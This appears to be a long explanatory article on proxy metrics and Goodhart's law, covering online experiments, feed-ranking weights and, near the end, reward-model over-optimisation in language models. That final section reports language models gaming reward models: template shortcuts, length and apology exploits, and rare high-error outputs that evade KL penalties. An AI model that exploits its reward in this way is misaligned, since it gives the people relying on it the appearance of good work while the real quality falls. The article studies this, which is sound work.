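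| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects with the target | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling noise with the target | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance of estimated effects | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With unlimited experiments, A comes first whether or not the company subtracts the noise covariance. With a limited number, the company knows the covariances in the last row only approximately. It knows the noise covariance very precisely, because that figure comes from millions of customers. Subtracting it reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but does not reduce the error in the last row.

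If the gap has a standard error of 0.4, the company picks A about 98% of the time without the correction and only 69% with it. To order the two proxies as dependably as before, the company would need a standard error one quarter as large. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, so this would take sixteen times as many.

The example depends on A having more shared noise than B. A clickbait-like proxy C might have a true covariance of 0.2 and a noise covariance of 2.0. Its estimated effects would then have a covariance of 2.2 with the target, so it would beat A however many experiments the company ran. Subtracting the noise covariance lowers this to 0.2, and with the same standard error the company would correctly prefer A about 98% of the time.

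The dispute is therefore about which pattern is more common. Shared noise mostly reflects the person-level relationship between two metrics, so it helps to rank proxies if those with a strong person-level relationship to the target also tend to have true effects that follow the target's. Bibaut and colleagues motivate their correction with the opposite case, but Provenzano treats it as a question each company has to answer from its own data.

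Provenzano also derives how many experiments a company needs before exact subtraction improves the ranking, in a simplified model with normal distributions:

v × r(2 + wr) / (w(1 − r²)).

Here r is the correlation, across candidates, between the true covariance and the noise covariance, and w is the spread of the noise covariances divided by the spread of the true ones. v is the error variance from a single experiment divided by the variance of the true covariances. Subtraction helps from the start if r is zero, but the required number of experiments grows without limit as r approaches 1.

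### Measuring agreement on separate customers

To find out whether shared noise is informative, Provenzano needed a way to measure how well each proxy tracks profit without assuming the answer. Subtracting the shared noise would mean assuming it is contamination, and leaving it in might favour the view that it is informative. Provenzano instead split each experiment's customers at random, as described earlier, and estimated the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other. The covariance of these estimates across experiments contains no shared noise on average. Provenzano then swapped the halves, averaged the two covariances and divided by the spreads of the true effects, also estimated by comparing the halves.

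The result is a very noisy estimate of the effect correlation. The values ranged from 0.15 to 1.43, and 16 of the 69 exceeded 1, the maximum for a true correlation. Provenzano therefore used only the order of the values.

Across the 63 candidates that had every measure in the comparison, this order had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the order by shared noise (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). Proxies with more strongly correlated noise thus tended to have true effects that followed profit more closely.

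The interval is too narrow because most candidates are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. Provenzano also chose 20 of the combinations partly for their correlation with profit in the same archive, but without those 20, the rank correlation across the remaining candidates was still about 0.6.

The choice of target may also have helped. Many of the proxies measure browsing and ordering, and a change that makes customers order more probably raises profit within a few weeks. If the same change annoyed customers and drove them away a year later, four weeks of extra data would not reveal it. The person-level relationship could be a worse guide for a longer-term target.

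How much shared noise helps also depends on how one measures it. The rank correlation is 0.69 across all 69 candidates, but falls to 0.34 if one compares raw covariances instead of correlations. In the simplified model with w = 1, subtraction would start to help at about 605 experiments using the first figure and about 151 using the second. The archive's 262 experiments fall between these thresholds, so the model cannot determine whether subtraction would help there.

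### How often each method orders two proxies correctly

Provenzano then simulated archives that resembled the real one but had known true effects. The table shows how often each method put a random pair of candidates in the right order. For the third column, Provenzano set shared noise to zero and left everything else unchanged.

| Treatment of shared noise | 262 experiments | 262 experiments, no shared noise | Unlimited experiments |
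|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it, with no correction | 81.7% | 60.2% | 90.9% |
| Keep it, but correct for noise in the proxy | 85.4% | 80.7% | 92.8% |
| Remove part of it | 78.8% | 80.7% | 93.0% |
| Remove all of it and calculate a slope | 73.0% | 71.5% | 93.5% |
| Remove all of it and rescale the slope | 64.3% | 63.2% | 100% |

With 262 experiments, the uncorrected method beat every method that removed shared noise, but with unlimited experiments it was the worst. The simulation gave all the methods the exact noise covariances, so better estimates of them would not have helped.

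The third column shows that the uncorrected method's advantage came from shared noise. Without that noise, its accuracy fell by more than 21 percentage points, below that of every correction in the table. The methods that remove all shared noise barely changed in accuracy, since they had not been using it. These methods differ only in how they scale the result, so the gap between the last two rows comes from scaling, not from subtracting the noise.

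With 262 experiments, the mild correction in the second row was the best or joint best in both cases. It uses Deming regression, which accounts for how noise in a proxy makes the fitted line too flat. But a company that only wants a shortlist might prefer no correction. On average, the uncorrected method found 67% of the true top five, compared with 52% for the mild correction and 21% for the most aggressive one. Provenzano considers these shortlist results the least certain in the study.

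The simulation did not include an archive where the shared noise is misleading, as it would be with many clickbait-like candidates. Setting the noise to zero only removes its help. The results therefore show how much subtraction hurts when the shared noise is informative, but not how much it protects a company when the noise is misleading.

The target's reliability helps explain why the two sides reach different conclusions. At a reliability of 0.104, the slope in the fourth row never overtook the uncorrected method, even with 1,000 experiments. At 0.60 it was ahead with 262 experiments, and at 0.951 with only 50. Provenzano's reconstruction puts the reliability of Bibaut and colleagues' simulated target above 0.97. The thresholds for overtaking are rough, because when Provenzano calibrated the simulation differently, the slope overtook the uncorrected method only at 0.951.

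Bibaut and colleagues also evaluated how accurately they could estimate covariances, not how well they could rank proxies. One of Provenzano's results shows that a less biased method can rank proxies less well. With 262 experiments, a hierarchical model like Google's gave almost unbiased estimates of ρ, while the uncorrected correlation was too low by about 0.19 on average. Yet the model ordered only 72% of pairs correctly, about ten percentage points fewer than the uncorrected correlation. Rankings are affected by random errors that differ between proxies, but not by a bias that affects them all equally.

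### When the same customers supply the decision and the payoff

Provenzano next tested the methods on real experiments. Each method ranked the candidate proxies using half of the archive. For the other half, Provenzano imagined launching every change that significantly raised a given proxy, then calculated the average effect on profit per launch. The launch decisions used data from one group of customers and the profit figures used data from another, an approach taken from Chou and colleagues. A method's reward was the rank correlation between its scores for the proxies and their average effects on profit.

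The uncorrected correlation had a reward of 0.249. With the same method and experiments, its reward rose to 0.562 when the decision and the profit figure came from the same customers.

This inflation can arise even when no change has any effect. A proxy's estimate must exceed zero by 1.96 standard errors to count as a significant rise, and the estimates that do so by luck average 2.34 standard errors. If the proxy's noise has a correlation of 0.36 with the noise in profit, profit measured on the same customers will also appear to rise, by 0.36 × 2.34, or about 0.83 standard errors. This was the false profit for the median candidate in Provenzano's calculation. At a reliability of 0.104, true profit effects have a standard deviation of about 0.34 standard errors, so the false profit is more than twice as large as a typical real effect. When the proxy and profit were measured on separate customers,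 the false profit was practically zero.

Chou and colleagues saw a similar distortion at Netflix. They compared a rule that required a significant gain on a new proxy with one that accepted a significant gain on either the old or the new proxy. The second rule looked far better when data from the same users was used both to make the decisions and to measure their results, but the two rules were about equal when separate users were used for each.

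On separate customers, the ranking of methods at Zalando broadly matched the simulation. The mild correction earned 0.286, the slope with all shared noise removed earned 0.211, and the most aggressive correction in the table earned 0.124. Ranking the candidates by the correlation of their sampling noise with profit earned the most, 0.305. That method uses only the relationship between metrics across customers and ignores the effects of past changes.

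This result is surprising because person-level correlations were poor guides in the headline and cancer drug examples. But those examples were about whether a particular proxy could be trusted, while the task here was to rank many related shopping metrics. The result also did not hold when Provenzano ranked candidates on the smaller of the platform's two product areas and tested them on the larger. In that case, the uncorrected correlation did better than shared noise alone.

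### How much 262 experiments can prove

None of the differences from the uncorrected correlation was statistically significant, so Provenzano relies on the overall pattern. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of six of the seven differences, and the predicted and actual differences had a rank correlation of 0.93. This is better evidence than any single comparison, but some agreement was likely because the simulation's settings came from the same archive and some of the seven methods are closely related.

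The archive also contains less information than its size suggests, because a few experiments with very large effects dominate the correlations. Provenzano measures this with an effective size:

effective size = (sum of d²)² / (sum of d⁴),

where d is an experiment's estimated effect on the proxy minus the average effect. If every d were equally large, the effective size would be 262. If they followed a normal distribution, it would be about 87. But if one d were ten times as large as all the others, it would be only about 13. For the median candidate at Zalando, it was ten.

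Two experiments caused much of this, and one or the other was the most influential for 88% of the candidates. Removing both raised the effective size to about 23 and did not weaken the link between shared noise and the other measures of how well a proxy tracks profit. The main finding therefore does not depend on them. But all the real data come from one company with one target, and Provenzano does not estimate how much money a better ranking would bring.

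### Three checks for a company's own data

Provenzano recommends that a team check its own archive before deciding whether to subtract shared noise:

1. Calculate the effective size for each candidate proxy. If the median is in the tens, aggressive corrections will probably make the ranking worse when the target is as noisy as Zalando's.
2. Split the customers in each experiment and measure how well each proxy tracks the target across the two halves. Then compare this ranking with the ranking by shared noise. A strong positive correlation means that subtraction would discard useful information.
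3. Rank the proxies on some experiments and test them on others, with separate customers for decisions and payoffs. Repeating the test with the same customers for both shows how much shared noise inflates the results.

When the archive is small, Provenzano recommends an uncorrected or mildly corrected slope if the shared noise is informative. If the noise is uninformative, the mildest correction is still the safest. With an effective size in the hundreds, the team should subtract the noise in either case, but expect little benefit if the noise is informative.

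This advice does not cover a clearly negative correlation in the second check. That would be the clickbait pattern, where the case for subtraction is strongest. The advice also applies only to ranking proxies against each other. A team that wants to know whether its proxy is better than the target, or how to weight the two in a blended score, needs the value of ρ. To estimate ρ, the team still has to remove the shared noise, and with a target as unreliable as Zalando's profit, even the corrected value will be very uncertain.

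## Ranking feeds by clicks and likes

In the company cases so far, people used a proxy to decide which changes to launch. A social media feed uses one each time someone opens the app. A program scores many candidate posts to estimate how much that person will value each one, then shows the highest-scoring posts first. Optimisation pressure is much higher than in a launch review because the program chooses among many posts instead of a handful of versions.

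### How a feed scores a post

Early recommenders relied on ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that Netflix started with star ratings, but it was hard to get people to rate everything they watched, so designers turned to clicks and other behaviour. Most feeds now predict several behaviours for each post and add up the predictions:

score = w₁ × chance of a click + w₂ × chance of a like + w₃ × chance of a reply + …

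Suppose the designers give a click a weight of 1, a like 5 and a reply 20. A post with predicted chances of 20%, 4% and 0.5% scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. A post that provokes an argument might have chances of 10%, 2% and 2%, which gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. It ranks higher, although it is predicted to get half as many clicks and likes.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of an ordinary like. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) cite internal company evidence that the weight on anger led to more misinformation and toxic content.

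Frequent behaviours are easier to predict. If 10,000 people see a post and 10% click, the platform has 1,000 clicks, and the click rate has a standard error of about 3% of its value. If 0.1% share the post, there are ten shares and the standard error is about 32%. If the platform asks one viewer in a thousand whether the post was worth their time, and one in five replies, it has two answers. Data from similar posts and people helps prediction models, but they still have far less of it for rare behaviours. One platform told the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

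Clicks are precise but reveal little about value, because people click before reading the post. Participants in the same workshop thought that behaviour requiring more effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, was usually a better guide to retention. In 2012, YouTube began maximising watch time as well as clicks. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run.

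### The best weights for users

Milli and colleagues derive the best weights in a model with one user and two producers, who each offer one item. The user would value one item more on reflection. For each behaviour, the platform's prediction for an item is

prediction = true value + bias + noise + producer's effort.

Bias is anything other than value that makes the user more or less likely to act, such as curiosity about a headline. Noise is the error from training on limited data. It is normally distributed and independent across behaviours, with a different variance for each. Effort is whatever the producer does to provoke the behaviour without improving the item.

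Setting effort aside for now, a behaviour's faithfulness to value is the expected difference in its prediction between the better item and the worse one. Likes are more faithful than clicks if people click on good and bad items at similar rates but mostly like the good ones.

The user benefits when the better item ranks first. The average gap between the two scores is the sum of weight × faithfulness over all behaviours. The noise in that gap has a variance of twice the sum of weight² × noise variance. The chance of the right order depends only on the gap divided by its standard deviation, and this ratio is highest when

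weight ∝ faithfulness / noise variance.

Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while likes have a faithfulness of 2. The table shows what happens as likes become harder to predict.

| Noise variance of likes | Best weight on likes | Right order, best weights | Right order, weights ignoring noise | Right order, clicks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 94% | 94% | 76% |
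| 2 | 50% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 33% | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 8 | 20% | 81% | 73% | 76% |

A designer who ignores noise and weights each behaviour by faithfulness alone always gives likes a weight of 67%. In the last row, this is worse than not using likes.

The formula resembles the one behind Google's composite proxies but, unlike Google's, does not account for differences in how clickable posts are that are unrelated to their value. More training data does not remove these differences, but in the model every behaviour favours the better item on average, so with enough data even clicks alone would almost always rank items correctly. When Milli and colleagues simulated many items that varied in this way, the formula no longer matched the best weights. On a platform with plenty of data, the formula probably gives clicks too much weight.

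### When producers adapt

Producers can raise a behaviour's prediction by putting in effort, for example by writing a clickbait title. In the model, the cost rises with the square of the effort, and some behaviours are more expensive to provoke than others. Each producer wants to rank first and weighs that against the cost. The result is

effort on a behaviour = f × weight / cost factor,

where f is the probability density of the noise at the average gap. It measures how likely a small push is to change the order.

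Both producers make the same effort, so the better item ranks first exactly as often as if neither had tried, and the best weights for the user stay the same. But the producers' effort is wasted, and the weights that waste the least depend on which behaviours take little effort to provoke. The weights below come from applying the model to the earlier example, with a noise variance of 4 for likes.

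| Cost of provoking a like, relative to a click | Best weight on likes for the user | Best weight on likes for producers |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33% | 33% |
| Equal | 33% | 74% |
| Four times | 33% | 94% |

When clicks and likes take equal effort to earn, producers do best if the ranking puts more weight on likes, because likes are noisier. Producers gain less from effort when luck largely decides the ranking. They also gain little when there is hardly any noise, because a small increase in effort then rarely changes the ranking. More noise can therefore leave producers either better or worse off.

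The result that users lose nothing from manipulation is the least convincing, because it assumes that both producers are equally willing to manipulate. Suppose only the producer of the worse item is willing to write clickbait, and this raises the item's click prediction by 1. The two items then have the same click prediction on average. If the platform keeps 67% of the weight on clicks, the chance of ranking the better item first falls from 84% to 69%. Dropping clicks altogether raises it to 76%. So when producers are not equally willing to manipulate, users also need weights that are hard to manipulate.

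Adaptation can also change the posts themselves. Leaked Facebook documents describe European political parties complaining that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. The model assumes that an item's true value is fixed, so it doesn't account for this kind of harm.

### Seventy million links

Milli and colleagues tried the user's formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used the links with at least 100,000 views in a given month of 2017, which accounted for 90% of views, and six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry). They gave a love a weight of 1 and every other reaction a weight equal to its correlation with loves. They calculated these weights each month and used them to rank the next month's links.

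The formula put most of the weight on love and wow, while weights that ignored noise favoured love and like. The formula's top links had more total value than those chosen by either the weights that ignored noise or Facebook's own weights of 1 for a like and 5 for everything else. The formula's links also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from more reliable websites.

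The result for total value is partly circular, because reactions determine both the ranking and the value. Misinformation and website quality are better evidence, since neither was used to define value. The experiment also departs from the model, which defines faithfulness as a difference in predictions that is small for a rare reaction. The experiment instead uses a correlation, which does not shrink in the same way, while the noise variance of a rare reaction is still small. Dividing the correlation by the variance can therefore give rare reactions too much weight. This unintended weighting may have contributed to the better links, along with the correction for noise.

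A platform with its own data could measure faithfulness more directly. Milli and colleagues suggest asking users whether they valued an item, then comparing how often each behaviour occurs on valued and unvalued items. To measure noise, the platform can retrain its model on random resamples of the data and see how much the predictions vary. Resistance to manipulation is the hardest to measure, and Milli and colleagues suggest relying on producers' testimony and knowledge of the platform.

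### Worse search results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Both of Bing's main business measures improved, with queries per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were more useful compared with the search results.

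Bing wanted a larger share of all searches, so counting queries had seemed natural. Kohavi and colleagues split the count into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since people may search more because they are struggling or less because they have given up. The remaining measure is sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back.

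Total queries can rise even when sessions fall. If people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, they make 20 queries. If worse results cut this to 9.9 sessions but raise the queries per session to 2.25, the total rises by 11%. The paper does not report sessions per user in the bug experiment, so the evidence that the product got worse is the bug itself. That is convincing enough, because nobody would argue that bad search results make the product better.

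Bing made sessions per user a key part of its main measure for experiments, but it is hard to change. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that effects across thousands of Bing experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.25%. If sessions per user has a standard deviation equal to its mean, a test needs about 2.5 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25% effect.

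Running the test for longer hardly helps. Kohavi and colleagues found that over 31 days, differences in the number of sessions between users grew faster than the average number of sessions. This cancelled the benefit of the extra users who joined the test, so the confidence interval for the percentage effect barely narrowed. Bing needed more users per day to narrow it.

The company still cares about revenue. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes a later measure that weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience.

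### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with two alternatives in a study of 806 users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

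The researchers used the same answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological | Stated-preference ranking compared with Twitter's |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD | Lower |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD | Lower |
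| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD | Lower |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD | Lower |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD | Higher |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD | No significant difference |

Overall, people wanted to see the tweets in Twitter's ranking slightly more than those in the chronological feed (+0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranking's political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preferences clearly diverged on political tweets, but not on tweets in general. Facebook seems to have reached a similar view. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it stopped giving political posts extra weight for predicted comments and shares in 2021.

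The stated-preference feed was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed showed fewer posts from political opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without this drop in posts from opponents.

The third feed also had the advantage that the researchers already knew every answer, which a platform would have to predict. If the platform's predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, it would get about a fifth of the improvement in stated preference that perfect knowledge allows. Taking a random set of tweets and keeping the half with the higher predicted answers would then raise stated preference by about 0.16 SD. That is more than the 0.06 SD that Twitter's ranking achieved, although Twitter could choose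 from a far larger pool.

Particular behaviours may explain some of the divergence. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 about personal values such as tradition and caring. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with people's own.

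The posts people liked or reposted also matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Yet X's published weights gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Milli and colleagues' formula would probably give replies less weight than likes, because replies are rarer and less faithful. The evidence on replies is thin. Only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8%) were replies, and Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested their explanation causally.

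### The case for engagement

People's behaviour may be a better guide to what they value than their survey answers. Someone who says they want serious news but spends every evening watching football clips may be giving the respectable answer. Engagement-ranked feeds also do well at getting people to come back, an outcome that surveys cannot distort.

Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. In experiments in 2020, feeds closer to chronological order reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The lasting advantage of ranking by clicks and likes suggests that they have some value as proxies.

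Surveys also have faults. Answers depend on the wording, and participants in the workshop often found differences between asking whether a post makes someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people give a 4 or 5, so the scores barely distinguish good posts from very good ones. A company can also pick a question to suit its purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

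Engagement can also be a reasonable proxy overall but fail at the extremes. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were less likely than average to be considered "good for the world" by users. A defender of engagement could accept this and use long holdbacks like Google's to correct the weights. If raising the weight on replies brings more replies but fewer returning users, the company can lower that weight again.

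This is a strong argument against abandoning behavioural signals, but it does not show that the existing weights are good. The groups with normal ranking also had quality filters and other adjustments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. It shows only that the whole system retains more people than a simple alternative. Retention is also not the same as value, because people may keep returning to a feed they would rather use less.

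Recalibration is slow too. Cunningham and colleagues note that finding the weights that maximise retention takes many large, long experiments, so platforms can explore only a few combinations. Platforms have much more data from ordinary use, but people who reply a lot differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. Holdbacks are therefore useful for detecting a badly chosen weight, but much less useful for finding the best one.

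### Training on what people say they want

A platform could drop the weights and train its ranking directly on whether people return, but that signal is noisy. Suppose half of users return the next day and one video raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points. A test would need about four million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and a feed has to score millions of videos.

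Predicting long-term value from early behaviour, as the surrogate index does, reduces this noise. But Schultzberg warns that if the prediction relies heavily on liked songs, a team can raise it by getting users to like more songs, even if nobody stays longer.

Survey answers about single posts are a compromise between clicks and retention. They reflect value more closely than clicks do, and unlike a user's decision to return, each answer is about a particular post. Several platforms in the workshop had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although not every question worked.

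Meta now uses this approach for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Randomly chosen users answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on these answers and names sparse data and bias as the main challenges.

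Endigest, a service that summarises engineering articles, outlines how Meta copes with having only thousands of answers a day:

1. It corrects for which users it asked and which of them answered.
2. It reduces the five-point answers to two categories.
3. It trains a small model on top of the main ranking model, which has already learned from far more plentiful behaviour such as likes and watch time.

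The third step does the most to control the variance, because the survey answers are only used to adjust existing predictions, which takes much less data than learning people's interests from scratch. But where answers are scarce, the new model probably still relies on the patterns in clicks and watch time that the surveys were meant to correct.

*Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that precision in identifying people's interests rose from 48.3% with the earlier signals to 63.2% with the survey model. Precision is the share of videos identified as a good match that really are a good match. It can rise because a model picks fewer, safer videos, so a rise in precision alone does not prove that the ranking improved. Meta also reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction, which is more relevant evidence because retention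 does not depend on the survey.

People can regret watching a video that matches their interests, so the survey question is still a proxy. Producers may find it harder to manipulate than likes because they cannot know which viewers will be surveyed. But the feed ranks videos by predicted answers, and producers can learn to imitate whatever earns a high prediction. Meta can detect this by surveying new users every day, because videos whose predicted ratings are too high should soon start to collect low ratings.

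## Training language models against a reward model

Meta's survey model predicts how viewers would rate videos they haven't rated. Companies similarly train language models against a reward model, which learns from human judgements how to score outputs. Optimisation pressure is higher than in a feed, because a language model can write new outputs that raise the score, while a feed only chooses among existing posts. Stronger optimisation can then lower the target even as the proxy keeps rising, which cannot happen in the normal model when ρ is positive.

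### From noisy judgements to a fixed score

The target is human judgement, because the company wants answers that people would prefer. Judgements are expensive to collect, and each one is noisy. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the company needs about 780 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, so people cannot supply the scores directly.

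Instead, people compare a limited number of pairs of answers. A reward model learns to score answers so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point higher than the other answer, about 73% of people should prefer A. Because the reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, it can score answers that nobody has judged. Training a language model to maximise these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

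A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its reliability is 1 and its quality as a proxy equals ρ, the correlation across outputs between the score and the output's true value. But noise in the human judgements used to train the reward model leaves fixed errors in it, and these are easier to exploit than random ones. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, it does so every time, and training can teach the language model to write more answers of that kind.

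### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model, just as the tutoring designers kept the best of five hints.

To measure how far this moves the policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. If a share u of the original outputs score lower than a given output, best-of-n sampling makes that output n × u^(n−1) times as likely. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so

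KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance is 1.4 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for the best of ten and only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further.

### A true score that rises and then falls

Measuring the target throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true score and called it the gold score. They had the large model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a version of GPT-3 against the small models and tracked both the small models' scores and the gold score.

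The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when comparing about 150 answers and fall to 0.66 when comparing 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

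Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the harm. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

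The models are old, and the gold score was only a proxy for what people want, so the experiment leaves out any harm from answers that fool the human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the target. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem.

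### The same pattern in newer systems

Many companies now use a language model as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on medical questions. The reward was GPT-4o-mini's score for each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs at least 20 times as much, both graded answers to a separate set of questions.

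Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 percentage points from its peak. Greater strictness alone could explain lower scores throughout, but not a fall while the other judge's scores rose. Because the stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers changed, the researchers also examined the answers themselves and found that the model was relying on template-like shortcuts.

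Other tasks show the same split:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Its reward rose, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.
- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. On 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 changed the other way.
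- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the rise and fall with best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, where the target is simply whether the answer is correct.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so harder selection does no harm. The article lists other patterns that researchers have derived under particular conditions, including a true score that only falls and one that falls before it rises.

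### Why the target can fall

For the target to fall, the outputs with the highest scores must be worse than those with merely high scores. Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of outputs | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Trick | 0.1% | 3 | −2 |

The proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.87 across these outputs. The next table shows the results of best-of-n sampling.

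| Answers compared | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance that a trick wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1% |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | −0.90 | 63% |

The top-scoring answer out of 30 is usually good, but a set of 1,000 usually contains at least one trick, and a trick always scores highest. Almost every top-scoring answer from a set of 1,000 is therefore either good or a trick, and among these the correlation between proxy and target is −1. A company that had checked 1,000 ordinary outputs would have seen about one trick and might well have dismissed it.

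This is extremal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought was the main cause of the fall they observed. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to favour length and keeps favouring it after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case in which a reward model accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

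### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Companies usually try to prevent this with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. They hope the reward model is accurate enough near the starting policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as the true value plus an error and found that whether this hope is justified depends on how rare very large errors are.

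A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The starting policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. If a new policy does so once in a hundred outputs, the average proxy score rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, which is less than the divergence from choosing the best of two answers. If the new policy instead produces an error above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average proxy score still rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats.

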